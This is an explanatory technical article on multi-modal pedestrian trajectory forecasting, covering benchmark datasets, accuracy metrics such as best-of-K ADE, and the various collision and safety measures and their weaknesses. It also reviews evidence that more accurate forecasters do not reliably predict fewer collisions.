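# Why multi-modal pedestrian trajectory prediction needs a safety objective as well as accuracy

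## What does a multi-modal pedestrian forecaster predict, and how is it trained and scored?

A pedestrian trajectory forecaster is a computer model that takes the positions of people over the last few seconds and predicts where they will walk over the next few. Self-driving cars and mobile robots need such forecasts to move among people, and crowd monitoring and the planning of buildings use them too. A *multi-modal* forecaster generates several different futures for one observed past, since somebody who has walked straight ahead for three seconds may carry on, turn off or stop. (The word has nothing to do here with combining images, text and sound.)

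Until the mid-2010s, most forecasters were sets of hand-written rules. The best known, the Social Force model of the 1990s, treats each pedestrian as a particle that is drawn towards a goal and pushed away from obstacles and other pedestrians, so collision avoidance is part of the equations. Most forecasters are now neural networks trained on recordings of real people. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025) reviews 155 papers from 2020 to 2024 and describes the change as nearly complete. A neural network has no repulsive force unless its designers add one. Otherwise it has to learn collision avoidance from the recordings, and how well it does so depends on the training objective.

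### The task

The standard task represents each person as a pair of coordinates on a plan seen from above, recorded every 0.4 seconds. The forecaster receives eight positions per person, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds or about six metres at an ordinary walking pace. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) used this split for an early and influential neural forecaster, and papers from 2026 still use it.

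Social LSTM gives each person a recurrent network that reads their path one step at a time, and the networks of nearby people share their internal states. For each future step, it outputs a Gaussian distribution, which gives an expected position and a margin of error around it. Human motion often does not fit a single Gaussian. *Social GAN* (Gupta et al., 2018) gives the example of two people walking towards each other, who can avoid a collision in many ways. A model that must predict one path does badly here because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible paths. If half of all walkers pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average path runs through the pillar.

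To fix this, researchers had the network generate K possible trajectories, usually by giving it a new random input for each one. On pedestrian benchmarks, K is almost always 20.

### The recordings

Nearly all of this work tests on ETH/UCY, two datasets from 2007 and 2009 with five scenes and 1,536 pedestrians in total. The table's locations come from *STRIDE* (2026), and its crowd sizes come from the evaluation in *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023).

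| Scene | Location | Mean number of people per 8-second sequence |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | University building entrance, Zurich | 1.4 |
| HOTEL | Hotel sidewalk with tram stop, Zurich | 2.7 |
| UNIV | University campus, Nicosia | 25.7 |
| ZARA1 | Shopping street, Nicosia | 3.3 |
| ZARA2 | Shopping street, Nicosia | 5.9 |

Researchers train on four scenes, test on the fifth, repeat this until each scene has served as the test, and average the five results. This leave-one-scene-out protocol ensures that the forecaster is always tested on a scene it was not trained on. It also gives the four sparse scenes four fifths of the weight in the average. The ETH scene has a mean of 1.4 people per sequence, so more than half of its sequences must contain a single pedestrian and therefore no possible collision between pedestrians. Finet and colleagues say the benchmark is small by present standards and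 has few complex interactions.

The second common source is the Stanford Drone Dataset. For *Learning Social Etiquette*, Robicquet, Sadeghian and colleagues (2016) filmed the Stanford campus from a quadcopter at about eighty metres, between classes, when the paths were busiest. They labelled more than 19,000 moving targets, including 11,200 pedestrians and 6,400 cyclists. Pedestrians make up 33% of the targets in one of the eight scenes and 87.5% in another, according to the dataset's page (Stanford, 2016). Positions are recorded in image pixels, so errors can't be compared with those on ETH/UCY, which are in metres. Weng and colleagues, like many others, use a reduced version that keeps only the pedestrians. It averages 1.5 people per sequence, so little of the original crowding remains.

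### The scores

Most papers measure accuracy with average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). ADE is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over all twelve steps, and FDE is that distance at the last step. Of the K predicted futures, papers usually score only the one closest to the single recorded path.

Let $y^{(k)}_{n,t}$ be the position of person $n$ at step $t$ in generated future $k$, and $y^{*}_{n,t}$ the recorded position. The error of future $k$ for person $n$ is

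$$e^{(k)}_n=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y^{(k)}_{n,t}-y^{*}_{n,t}\rVert ,$$

with $T=12$. For $N$ people the best-of-K score is

$$\mathrm{ADE}_K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{k}\,e^{(k)}_n .$$

For FDE, replace $e^{(k)}_n$ by the distance at step $T$ alone. (The distance here is the plain one, as in the survey by Finet and colleagues. Alahi and colleagues described ADE as a mean square error, and Weng and colleagues print their formulas with squared distances while reporting metres.)

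The minimum in this formula stands inside the sum over people, so the best future for one person may come from a different generated scene than the best future for the next. The joint version reverses the order:

$$\mathrm{joint\ ADE}_K=\min_{k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{(k)}_n .$$

It averages over everyone in a generated scene first and only then picks the best scene. Joint FDE does the same with final distances.

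An invented example shows how much the order matters. Ana and Ben approach each other in a corridor. In the recording, Ana keeps to the north side and Ben to the south, and they pass. The forecaster generates two futures.

| Generated future | Ana's error | Ben's error | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both take the north side | 0.1 m | 0.9 m | 0.5 m |
| 2: both take the south side | 0.7 m | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |

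Ordinary ADE uses Ana's path from the first future and Ben's from the second, which gives 0.1 m, an excellent score. Joint ADE must use the same future for both, which gives 0.4 m. Ana and Ben walk into each other in both futures.

The difference is similar but less extreme on real data. Weng and colleagues re-evaluated seven published forecasters and found joint errors about twice as large as the ordinary ones. The gap grows with the crowd, because more people means more chances to combine lucky guesses from different predictions of the scene. For MemoNet, one of the seven, the ordinary error is 0.41 m and the joint error 0.50 m in the sparse ETH scene, compared with 0.24 m and 0.69 m in the crowded UNIV scene. Joint scores came from vehicle forecasting, and in 2023 hardly any pedestrian papers reported them.

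Both versions share the weakness of ignoring nineteen of the twenty futures. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) reports that SingularTrajectory, a diffusion-based forecaster, has an ADE of 0.35 m and an FDE of 0.42 m in the ETH scene when only the best of 20 samples counts. Averaged over all 20, the errors are 1.47 m and 2.78 m. Some of that spread is legitimate, since a forecaster should predict futures in both directions for a person who might turn left or right, and most of them will be wrong. But a vehicle cannot identify the best future in advance. Finet and colleagues add that with a large K, even samples scattered evenly over the area can score well, and that the scores of many leading models differ by only centimetres.

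An alternative is to fit a probability density to the samples and measure the likelihood it assigns to the recorded path. This score uses every sample, but Weng and colleagues object that it gives no credit for plausible futures that were not recorded. Best-of-K scores remain the norm. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that they favour multi-modal predictors but uses them for comparability.

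### Marginal and joint prediction

The models differ in the same way as the two scores. Marginal prediction produces each person's future separately, though it may take the neighbours' past movements into account, while joint prediction produces one consistent future for everyone together.

A forecaster that knows the neighbours' past can still predict paths that are inconsistent with each other. *JACoP* (Liu, Mrdovic and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier methods treat people's futures as independent once the shared past is given. Suppose Ana and Ben each take the north side half of the time, but always end up on opposite sides. A marginal forecaster can get each person's probabilities exactly right, but if it then draws the two paths independently, it puts Ana and Ben on the same side in half of its scenes.

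Joint prediction is harder because the number of possible combinations grows with every person added, and the number of people changes from scene to scene. Finet and colleagues suggest that this is why most early work used marginal prediction. They also point out that a forecaster whose architecture generates whole scenes may still be trained on a loss that scores each person separately.

### How the generator learns

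All the common training methods use examples that pair an observed past with the one future that followed it. They differ in how they train the model to predict several futures when each example contains only one.

**Best-of-K loss.** The most direct method is to train on the score itself. Gupta and colleagues draw K futures for a training example and penalise only the closest:

$$\mathcal{L}=\min_{k}\lVert Y-\hat{Y}^{(k)}\rVert ,$$

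where $Y$ is the recorded path and $\hat{Y}^{(k)}$ the k-th sample. The other samples go uncorrected, so the network can spread them over the places where a person might go. Without this loss, the same authors found, the network barely responded to its random input: drawing 20 samples instead of one lowered the average ADE only from 0.74 m to 0.67 m. Training with the best-of-20 loss brought it to 0.58 m. The spread has a price, however. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that the loss leads to approximately the square root of the true probability density, suitably rescaled. A spot nine times as likely as another then gets only about three times as many samples, and unlikely futures turn up too often.

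**Adversarial training** uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a pedestrian's past movement and some random noise into a path, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated paths from recorded ones. Gupta and colleagues hoped that the discriminator would learn the unwritten rules of walking among other people and reject paths that broke them. In principle, this training can penalise the generator for a collision, but only if the discriminator has learned to recognise one. Training is also unstable, and the generator may settle on a few outputs that reliably pass the discriminator.

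In a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), an encoder compresses the recorded future into a short random code during training, and a decoder rebuilds the path from the code and the observed past. A penalty keeps the codes close to a distribution that depends only on the past. At test time, when there is no recorded future, the model draws codes from that distribution and decodes each into a path. AgentFormer, a widely used example, adds a best-of-K loss term and a second training stage that makes the K futures more varied.

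**Diffusion and flow matching.** These are the methods behind many of the forecasters of 2025 and 2026. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, until what began as pure noise has become a set of paths. Flow matching simplifies the route. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MoFlow*, mix a recorded scene $Y$ with random noise $Z$ in varying proportions,

$$Y_s=(1-s)Z+sY,\qquad 0\le s<1,$$

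and train a network to predict the direction $Y-Z$ that leads from the noise to the recording. To generate a scene, the model starts from new noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. Samples drawn this way independently of each other often overlap, and the many steps make sampling slow. Fu and colleagues therefore generate all K scenes together, correct only the one nearest to the recording, and train a second network that does the job in one step, about 100 times faster.

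The best-of-K idea from 2018 is still in use, although the generative models have changed. *SpecFlow* (Xu, Han and Zhou, 2026) applies flow matching to accelerations and computes positions from them, which keeps position, speed and acceleration consistent. The model generates 20 scenes and trains on the one nearest to the recorded scene. Its best-of-20 ADE and FDE on ETH/UCY average 0.15 m and 0.22 m, against 0.58 m and 1.18 m for the best variant in the Social GAN paper.

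That is a large gain in accuracy, but a forecaster's ADE and FDE don't show whether the people it generates collide. Each displacement score, and each loss except the discriminator's, compares a person's generated path with the path that person took. None includes the distance between two generated people, or between a generated person and a wall. Joint ADE comes closest because it keeps each scene whole, but it can still be low when people collide. Suppose two people passed half a metre apart, and a forecaster shifts each of them 0.2 m towards the other. Their bodies now overlap, but the joint ADE is at most 0.2 m, which is lower than the five-scene average of any forecaster that Weng and colleagues tested. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (Jing, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a forecaster to fit the recordings also does not directly optimise compliance with social conventions or the rules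 of the scene.

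## What counts as a safe predicted path?

Papers on pedestrian forecasting use the word "safe" in at least four senses, and often don't distinguish between them. It can mean that the predicted people don't collide with each other, that nobody walks through a wall, that people keep a socially normal distance, or that a vehicle relying on the forecast is unlikely to hurt anyone. A forecast can be safe in one sense and not in another. If it shows two strangers crossing an empty square shoulder to shoulder, they don't collide, but they are closer than strangers normally walk. A forecast without any collisions may still show a child standing on the kerb who is about to run into the road, and a vehicle relying on it could hit the child.

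*SafeCritic* (van der Heiden, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to separate the senses of "safe". It calls a path "unsafe" if it collides with another road user and "infeasible" if it goes through a static object such as a building, a tree or a car. An infeasible path is always an error, provided the map is right, because nobody can walk through a wall. A predicted contact between people is improbable but not impossible, since people do sometimes bump into each other.

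Social distance is harder to define. Van der Heiden and colleagues mention personal space and keeping to the right as hidden rules of walking, but their collision count covers neither. A fixed minimum distance would not work well, because friends walk much closer together than strangers do. Weng and colleagues classify 44% of pedestrians in the ETH/UCY recordings as moving in parallel with someone else. Many of these people would break a one-metre minimum, while a minimum that suits couples would let strangers brush past each other. A sensible rule therefore must consider who is walking with whom, and probably who can see whom (TIGFlow-GRPO uses a reward based on the walker's field of view).

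The risk from a vehicle depends on the planner as well as the forecast, and the usual measures of pedestrian collisions don't include a vehicle. In traffic law, the people at risk are called *vulnerable road users*. The European Union's 2010 directive on intelligent transport systems applies the term to non-motorised road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and to motorcyclists and people with disabilities or reduced mobility. The collision measures are cruder, because they give everyone in a scene the same size, whether the person is walking alone, pushing a pram or using a wheelchair.

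### Counting contacts

Let

$$d^{(k)}_{nm,t}=\lVert y^{(k)}_{n,t}-y^{(k)}_{m,t}\rVert$$

be the distance between persons $n$ and $m$ at step $t$ of generated future $k$. The measures of contact all compare such a distance with a threshold $r$. They differ in what they then add up.

Van der Heiden and colleagues count the contacts themselves. Their formula, as printed, is

$$\mathrm{NC}=\sum_{i,j}\sum_{t}\delta_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}\big(\hat Y_i^t-\hat Y_j^t<\epsilon\big),\qquad \epsilon=0.10 .$$

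The symbol $\delta_{ij}$, the Kronecker delta, equals 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same person and 0 otherwise, so this would count only a person's contact with themselves. The evident intention is the opposite:

$$\mathrm{NC}=\sum_{n\neq m}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\big[d_{nm,t}<0.10\ \mathrm{m}\big].$$

Even in this form, the sum counts each pair twice and counts every step of an overlap as a separate contact. Two people who overlap for two seconds add five times as much to the sum as two who collide head-on and separate within one step.

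Most other papers report a rate. TrajNet++, a benchmark introduced in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020), designates one *primary pedestrian* in each scene and reports how often that person collides with a neighbour. The same rate appears in the work of Kothari and Alahi (2022), in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, where they evaluate SGANv2, a successor to Social GAN. For one generated future per scene, it amounts to

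$$\mathrm{Col}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,m\neq p,\ t:\ d_{pm,t}<r\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of test scenes and $p$ the primary pedestrian in each. If two of the neighbours walk through each other, the rate stays the same. TrajNet++ also consists mainly of scenes in which the primary pedestrian interacts with somebody, so its rates tend to be higher than an average over everyone in an ordinary recording.

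The benchmark's companion measure, Col-II, checks the primary pedestrian's predicted path for collisions with the paths the neighbours actually took. A low value means the forecast fits what the neighbours went on to do, which is closer to accuracy than to collision avoidance. In *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, the Social Force model has no collisions among its own predicted paths but a Col-II of 13.1%.

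Weng and colleagues include everybody, in every sample. Their mean collision rate is the share of predicted people who come too close to at least one other person in the same generated future:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{mean}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,m\neq n:\ n\text{ and }m\text{ collide in future }k\big].$$

They also compute the rate for only the future with the lowest joint ADE. They expected this rate to be the lower of the two, because that future is closest to a recording with few collisions. For the forecaster AgentFormer in the crowded UNIV scene, the two rates are 20% and 36%. The published table's title and header row conflict on which is which, although other tables in the same paper label the lower set of figures as the mean.

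A stricter option is to reject the whole scene if anyone in it collides. Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization*, use this *scene collision rate* for road traffic. With $c_k$ collisions in future $k$,

$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[c_k>0],\qquad 
\mathrm{pSCR}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathbf{1}[c_k>0].$$

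The version on the right weights each future by the probability $\pi_k$ that the forecaster assigns to it. The rationale is that a colliding future does little harm if the forecaster gives it a very low probability. For QCNet, a vehicle forecaster, the plain rate is 0.86% and the weighted rate is 0.29%. With weighting, a forecaster can improve its score without changing any path, by moving probability away from the futures with collisions. Forecasters that only draw $K$ samples give each the same weight, so the two rates are equal.

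A hypothetical forecast shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a forecaster generates 20 futures for a scene with 25 people. Ana and Ben overlap in ten of those futures, which have a combined probability of 10% according to the forecaster. No other pair overlaps in any of the 20.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean collision rate | 4% |
| Probability-weighted scene collision rate | 10% |
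| Scene collision rate | 50% |
| Collision rate in the best joint future | 0% or 8% |
| Primary-pedestrian rate, averaged over the 20 futures | 50% if Ana or Ben is the primary pedestrian, otherwise 0% |

A "collision rate of 4%" therefore means little without its denominator, and rates from papers with different denominators can't be ranked against each other.

Whether a predicted path counts as safe also depends on how much of it is checked for collisions. *Social NCE* (2020) reports collisions over only the first four steps (1.6 seconds) for Social-STGCNN and Trajectron++, but over the full horizon for the models it tests on TrajNet++. The stated reason is that the first two forecasters do not account for neighbours' latest positions as the prediction proceeds, which gives them a notoriously high collision rate over longer periods. That description is fair, but a collision rate ought to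 measure this weakness.

### How close is a collision?

Some papers give a body radius, and others give the distance between two people's centres, which is twice the radius. The table lists all values converted to distances between centres.

| Source | Distance that counts as a collision | Where the check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Heiden and colleagues | 0.10 m | At each step |
| Weng and colleagues | 0.2 m (radius 0.1 m) | Along the path between steps |
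| Liu and colleagues | 0.2 m | At each step |
| Azevedo and colleagues | 1 m (driving datasets) | At each step |

An adult is roughly 0.45 m wide at the shoulders and perhaps 0.25 to 0.3 m deep. Two people facing each other with their centres 0.2 m apart would partly overlap, and at 0.10 m they would overlap almost entirely. The pedestrian thresholds in the table therefore count only gross overlaps and miss many contacts that would hurt.

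The thresholds are this small because larger ones would count real, recorded pedestrians as colliding. Liu and colleagues say they chose 0.2 m to match the minimal number of collisions in the recordings. This bases the threshold on the data rather than on the size of the human body, and the data contain errors because somebody has to mark or track each person's position in a video.

In *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023) compared collision radii of 0.1 m and 0.2 m, or 0.2 m and 0.4 m between centres, on the same recorded paths and predictions. The recorded paths contained collisions in only one of the five ETH/UCY scenes, ZARA2, with the smaller radius, but in four of the five with the larger one. This surprised them, because real collisions between pedestrians are very rare. When they animated the paths, they found that the metric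 sometimes counted people walking in a group as colliding. A few group members came so close that they overlapped even at the smaller radius.

Dense crowds make the problem worse. Korbmacher and colleagues used laboratory recordings from the Jülich research centre in which two streams of people walk through a corridor in opposite directions, at up to 3.8 people per square metre. When the radius increases from 0.1 m to 0.2 m, collisions in the recorded paths go from almost none to a great many, and the number of predicted collisions nearly doubles. They conclude that 0.2 m is too large for such crowds, but the disc's shape is more likely the problem. A disc of that radius is only 0.4 m across, narrower than most adults' shoulders. People in a crowd turn sideways and stand chest to back, so a disc wide enough for the shoulders is too deep for the chest. Korbmacher and colleagues note that an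 ellipse would be more accurate, although it would require the forecaster to predict which way each person faces.

Some recent work nevertheless uses the larger disc. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) criticises forecasters for treating people as points and describes a recent metric that gives each person a radius of 0.2 m.

Collision rates may not be comparable even when studies use the same threshold. At a stated threshold of 0.2 m, Weng and colleagues find that 2.1% of recorded people in UNIV collide, while Liu and colleagues find 3.5%. Weng and colleagues check along the path and Liu and colleagues check only its end points, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Something else must differ, perhaps the data preparation or the code. The formula in the supplement by Liu and colleagues compares a squared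 distance with 0.2. This is probably a slip in the notation, but taken literally it would raise the threshold to 0.45 m and count more encounters as collisions.

### Between two frames

Checking the distance between two people only at each frame can miss a collision, even with a threshold of 0.4 m. Two people who walk towards each other at 1.3 m/s, an ordinary pace, close the gap between them at 2.6 m/s, or 1.04 m per 0.4-second step. They can be 0.52 m apart in one frame and 0.52 m apart in the next, after walking straight through each other.

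Two people walking head-on move 1.04 m relative to each other between frames but are within 0.2 m of each other for only 0.4 m of that, so a frame falls inside the collision in about 38% of head-on encounters. With a threshold of 0.10 m, the share is 19%. A frame check at those distances therefore misses most head-on collisions, the most serious kind between walkers. It still flags harmless contacts between people walking side by side in a group, because their distance hardly changes from one frame to the next. At 16 frames per second, the rate of the Jülich recordings, head-on walkers would close only 0.16 m between frames, and the check would catch their collisions.

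Checking the path between frames catches these pass-throughs. Weng and colleagues do this by connecting each person's successive positions with straight segments and counting a collision if two people's segments for the same step come within 0.2 m. Read literally, however, this test compares all the ground two people cover in 0.4 seconds, regardless of when they are at each point. A person walking at 1.3 m/s covers 0.52 m per step, so someone following in the same line less than 0.72 m behind would count as colliding. That may be why the recorded collision rate in their data is 2.8% for people walking behind or ahead of one another and only 1.0% for people in groups.

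A more exact test uses relative position. If $a$ is the vector from one person to the other at the start of a step and $b$ the same vector at the end, and both walk at constant velocity in between, their closest approach is

$$\min_{0\le s\le 1}\lVert a+s(b-a)\rVert .$$

For the two head-on walkers, $a$ and $b$ have the same length and point in opposite directions, so the minimum distance is zero, halfway through the step. For the follower, the minimum is the full distance to the person in front. The calculation takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to check distances only at the frames.

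### Walls, trees and parked cars

To measure infeasible paths, researchers need a map. Vehicle forecasting can use detailed maps of lanes and drivable areas, but pedestrians don't keep to lanes, and for ETH/UCY somebody had to mark by hand where a person can walk. Liu and colleagues take such a map $M$, in which walkable points have the value 1, and compute an environmental collision rate,

$$\mathrm{EnvCR}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,t:\ M(y^{(k)}_{n,t})\neq 1\big].$$

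One safety measure is the share of predicted paths with at least one position on forbidden ground. Like the mean collision rate, it includes every sample, not just the best one.

This measure, too, checks only the positions at each frame. A pedestrian covers about half a metre between frames, so a predicted path can cross a railing or a thin wall without having a position on it. The measure also checks only the centre of the person, so a path that puts someone's shoulder inside a wall can still pass the check.

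By this measure, Liu and colleagues find that 2.2% of the *recorded* paths in UNIV and 0.2% of those in ZARA2 are infeasible. Since people can't walk through walls, either the map or the tracked positions must be slightly off, or the map forbids ground that people do use, such as a lawn. A forecaster that reproduced the recordings perfectly would still have a violation rate of 2.2% in UNIV, so differences smaller than this between good forecasters mean little.

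Maps also leave out places where people could walk but normally don't. Van der Heiden and colleagues give the example of the narrow gap between two parked cars. A path through the gap is feasible but a poor prediction for most people.

### Time to collision and severity

Korbmacher and colleagues object that a yes-or-no collision count doesn't distinguish a shoulder brush from a head-on crash, and that it gives a scene with several collisions the same score as a scene with one. The count also ignores near misses. With a threshold of 0.2 m, two people who run past each other 0.21 m apart and two people on opposite sides of a public square count as equally safe.

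Traffic safety researchers have long worked with near misses, because actual crashes are too rare to study at a single junction. One of their standard measures is *time to collision* (TTC), the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and direction. Korbmacher and colleagues adapt it to pedestrians. For two people with relative position $x$, relative velocity $v$ and body radius $R$, it is the earliest time at which their centres are $2R$ apart:

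$$\tau=\frac{-x\cdot v-\sqrt{(x\cdot v)^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\big(\lVert x\rVert^2-4R^2\big)}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

If the formula has no real, positive solution, the two pedestrians are not on a collision course and $\tau$ is infinite. If they already overlap, $\tau$ is zero by convention. Ana and Ben, 3 m apart and walking straight at each other at 1.3 m/s each, have a TTC of 1.0 second with a radius of 0.2 m and 1.08 seconds with a radius of 0.1 m. The choice of radius, which changed the collision counts so much, makes little difference to TTC, and the same was true in the paper's results. TTC can also flag a collision that happens between frames. In the last frame before Ana and Ben pass through each other, when they are still 0.52 m apart, their TTC is below 0.15 seconds at either radius.

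To get one score for a whole test set, the authors take each person's shortest TTC at each step, cap it at 12 seconds, average over all people and steps, and invert the average:

$$\mathrm{ITTC}=\frac{NT}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big\{\min_{j\neq i}\tau_{ij}(t),\,12\ \mathrm{s}\big\}} .$$

Lower values are better, but averaging dilutes rare events. If a scene has ten people over twelve steps, and nobody is on a collision course except one pair that overlaps in a single step, the score is less than 2% higher than in a scene without any conflict. The cap, which the authors call arbitrary, also affects the score because most pairs in a sparse scene have the capped value.

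TTC is also limited by its assumption of constant velocity. People often walk towards each other and step aside late, which produces a low TTC even though they don't collide. Two people who pass a hand's breadth apart without ever being on a collision course have an infinite TTC throughout. *Post-encroachment time*, another measure from traffic safety research, handles some of these cases better. It applies when two paths cross, and is the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian clears the path of a bicycle half a second before it comes through, the post-encroachment time is half a second. The measure uses the paths themselves, so it needs no assumption about velocity, but it does require interpolation when positions are given only every 0.4 seconds.

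Both measures describe how close a collision is, not how severe it would be. Severity depends on closing speed and on who or what is involved. Two friends whose shoulders touch have a closing speed near zero, while two walkers who meet head-on have a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, and a car brings far more mass and speed than a pedestrian. Closing speed can be calculated from the predicted positions, so weighting a forecaster's collisions by it would take almost no extra computation. *Intelligent Pedestrian Model as a Risk-Based Framework for Pedestrian Prioritization* (2026) proposes a broader risk score that has separate components for exposure and severity and also accounts for the surroundings, the infrastructure and people's behaviour. Its experiments on ETH/UCY use a single test split and cover only exposure, estimated from each person's observed motion.

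## Do more accurate forecasters predict fewer collisions?

More accurate forecasters do not reliably predict fewer collisions. Between 2018 and 2022, leading forecasters more than halved their best-of-20 error on ETH/UCY but still predicted collisions at many times the recorded rate. Newer models showed much the same pattern in re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy and safety are loosely rather than inversely related, and the relation depends on the kind of accuracy.

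### Seven forecasters from 2018 to 2022

The best older evidence comes from Weng and colleagues, who re-evaluated seven forecasters in 2023. They used the released models where these existed and retrained the others. Every forecaster received only past positions, which put Y-Net at a disadvantage because it was designed to use a map. The table gives averages over the five scenes, except for the last column, which gives the collision rate in the crowded UNIV scene. Collision rates are means over all 20 futures.

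| Forecaster | Year | ADE | Joint ADE | Collision rate | Collision rate, UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 2018 | 0.528 m | 0.589 m | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 2020 | 0.316 m | 0.445 m | 11.3% | 28.1% |
| PECNet | 2020 | 0.302 m | 0.471 m | 9.2% | 21.8% |
| Y-Net | 2021 | 0.257 m | 0.475 m | 11.1% | 26.5% |
| AgentFormer | 2021 | 0.233 m | 0.384 m | 6.3% | 20.4% |
| View Vertically | 2022 | 0.267 m | 0.408 m | 7.7% | 21.2% |
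| MemoNet | 2022 | 0.219 m | 0.428 m | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Recorded paths | | | | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Across the seven forecasters, accuracy and collision rate are almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.1 between ADE and collision rate. MemoNet, the most accurate, has an ADE 59% lower than Social GAN's but a higher collision rate, at 9.2% compared with 7.1%. AgentFormer is nearly as accurate as MemoNet and has the fewest collisions of all. Without Social GAN, the more accurate forecasters tend to predict somewhat fewer collisions. Seven models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but even AgentFormer predicts collisions about twelve times as often as they occur in the recorded paths.

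Social GAN's joint ADE is only 12% higher than its ordinary ADE, whereas MemoNet's is almost double. Mixing paths from different scenes therefore improves Social GAN's accuracy little, which suggests that its 20 scenes are much alike. This may explain its low collision rate, because a forecaster that keeps each person close to one plausible path predicts fewer odd paths through the crowd, though it is inaccurate when people do something else.

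The excess of collisions is largest where people have to avoid each other. Weng and colleagues found that AgentFormer predicted collisions for 20.1% of pedestrians who came near somebody walking in a different direction, compared with 1.1% in the recordings. The gap was smaller for people walking in parallel with someone else, at 10.3% compared with 1.0%, so friends brushing shoulders can't explain the excess.

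On the Stanford Drone Dataset, the same paper reports a mean collision rate of 0.00 for every forecaster. This probably doesn't show that the forecasts are safe. The dataset is sparse, and it gives positions in pixels, while the only collision radius in the paper is 0.1 metres. If the code applied 0.1 to positions in pixels, two people would have counted as colliding only if they came within about 8 millimetres of each other.

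### A forecaster that ignores everyone else

Kothari and Alahi tested how much a good best-of-20 score proves by building a forecaster that needs no training data and ignores other people. Their *uniform predictor* takes a person's last observed velocity and generates 20 paths by combining five directions (straight ahead, and 25 or 50 degrees to either side) with four speeds (25%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the current speed).

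They compared it with three published neural networks on ETH/UCY. The averages below are approximate because the paper rounds each scene's error to the nearest ten centimetres. The collision rates are for the primary pedestrian, so they can't be compared with those of Weng and colleagues.

| Forecaster | Best-of-20 ADE | Best-of-3 ADE | Collision rate | Collision rate, UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
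| Uniform predictor | 0.32 m | 0.62 m | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| STGAT | 0.38 m | 0.60 m | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.42 m | 0.60 m | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 0.44 m | 0.94 m | 8.7% | 10.9% |

The uniform predictor has the lowest best-of-20 error of the four. Kothari and Alahi reasonably cite its collisions as proof that it is a poor forecaster, but two of the three trained networks have even higher collision rates. One is the Trajectory Transformer, which, like the uniform predictor, ignores other people. The other is Social-STGCNN, which was built to model interactions between people. Social-STGCNN also has a higher collision rate than a constant-velocity model, in which everyone walks straight on at their last observed speed without avoiding anyone. The constant-velocity model's collision rate is 9.7% on average and 20.3% in UNIV.

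Kothari and Alahi recommend scoring the best of three samples instead of the best of 20. With three samples, the uniform predictor no longer leads, but it trails STGAT and Social-STGCNN by only about two centimetres. The score is still not sensitive to collisions. In their comparison on the TrajNet++ benchmark, PECNet has the lowest best-of-3 ADE, 0.4 m, but its collision rate is 10.7%, close to the constant-velocity model's 10.9%. Social GAN has a higher ADE, 0.5 m, but collides in 3.5% of cases.

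Hand-made rules have produced strong results outside this experiment too. Finet and colleagues note that even simple linear models can do surprisingly well on ADE and FDE.

### Why best-of-20 scores favour spread

Only the closest sample counts towards a best-of-20 error. Once several samples cover the most likely route, adding another there hardly reduces the error, whereas putting it in an area with no samples prevents a large error on the rare occasions when the person goes there.

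A short calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that a person's future position is a single number $x$ with true probability density $q(x)$, and that the forecaster draws $K$ samples from a density $p(x)$. If $K$ is large, the expected distance from $x$ to the nearest sample is about $1/(2Kp(x))$, so the expected score is

$$\int \frac{q(x)}{2K\,p(x)}\,dx .$$

The density that minimises this is proportional to $\sqrt{q(x)}$ rather than $q(x)$. Thiede and Brahma state this square-root result for any number of dimensions, but for a position on a plane, the same rough calculation gives $q(x)^{2/3}$, a milder distortion in the same direction.

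Thiede and Brahma also checked the one-dimensional case numerically. They drew 50,000 target points from a normal distribution and measured the distance from each one to the nearest of 256 samples drawn from a narrower or wider version of that distribution. The square-root version, which is 41% wider than the true distribution, scored best. A forecaster that had learned the true probabilities perfectly would therefore score worse than one that exaggerated the spread. For this reason, they consider the score problematic for comparing models, particularly when only some were trained on it.

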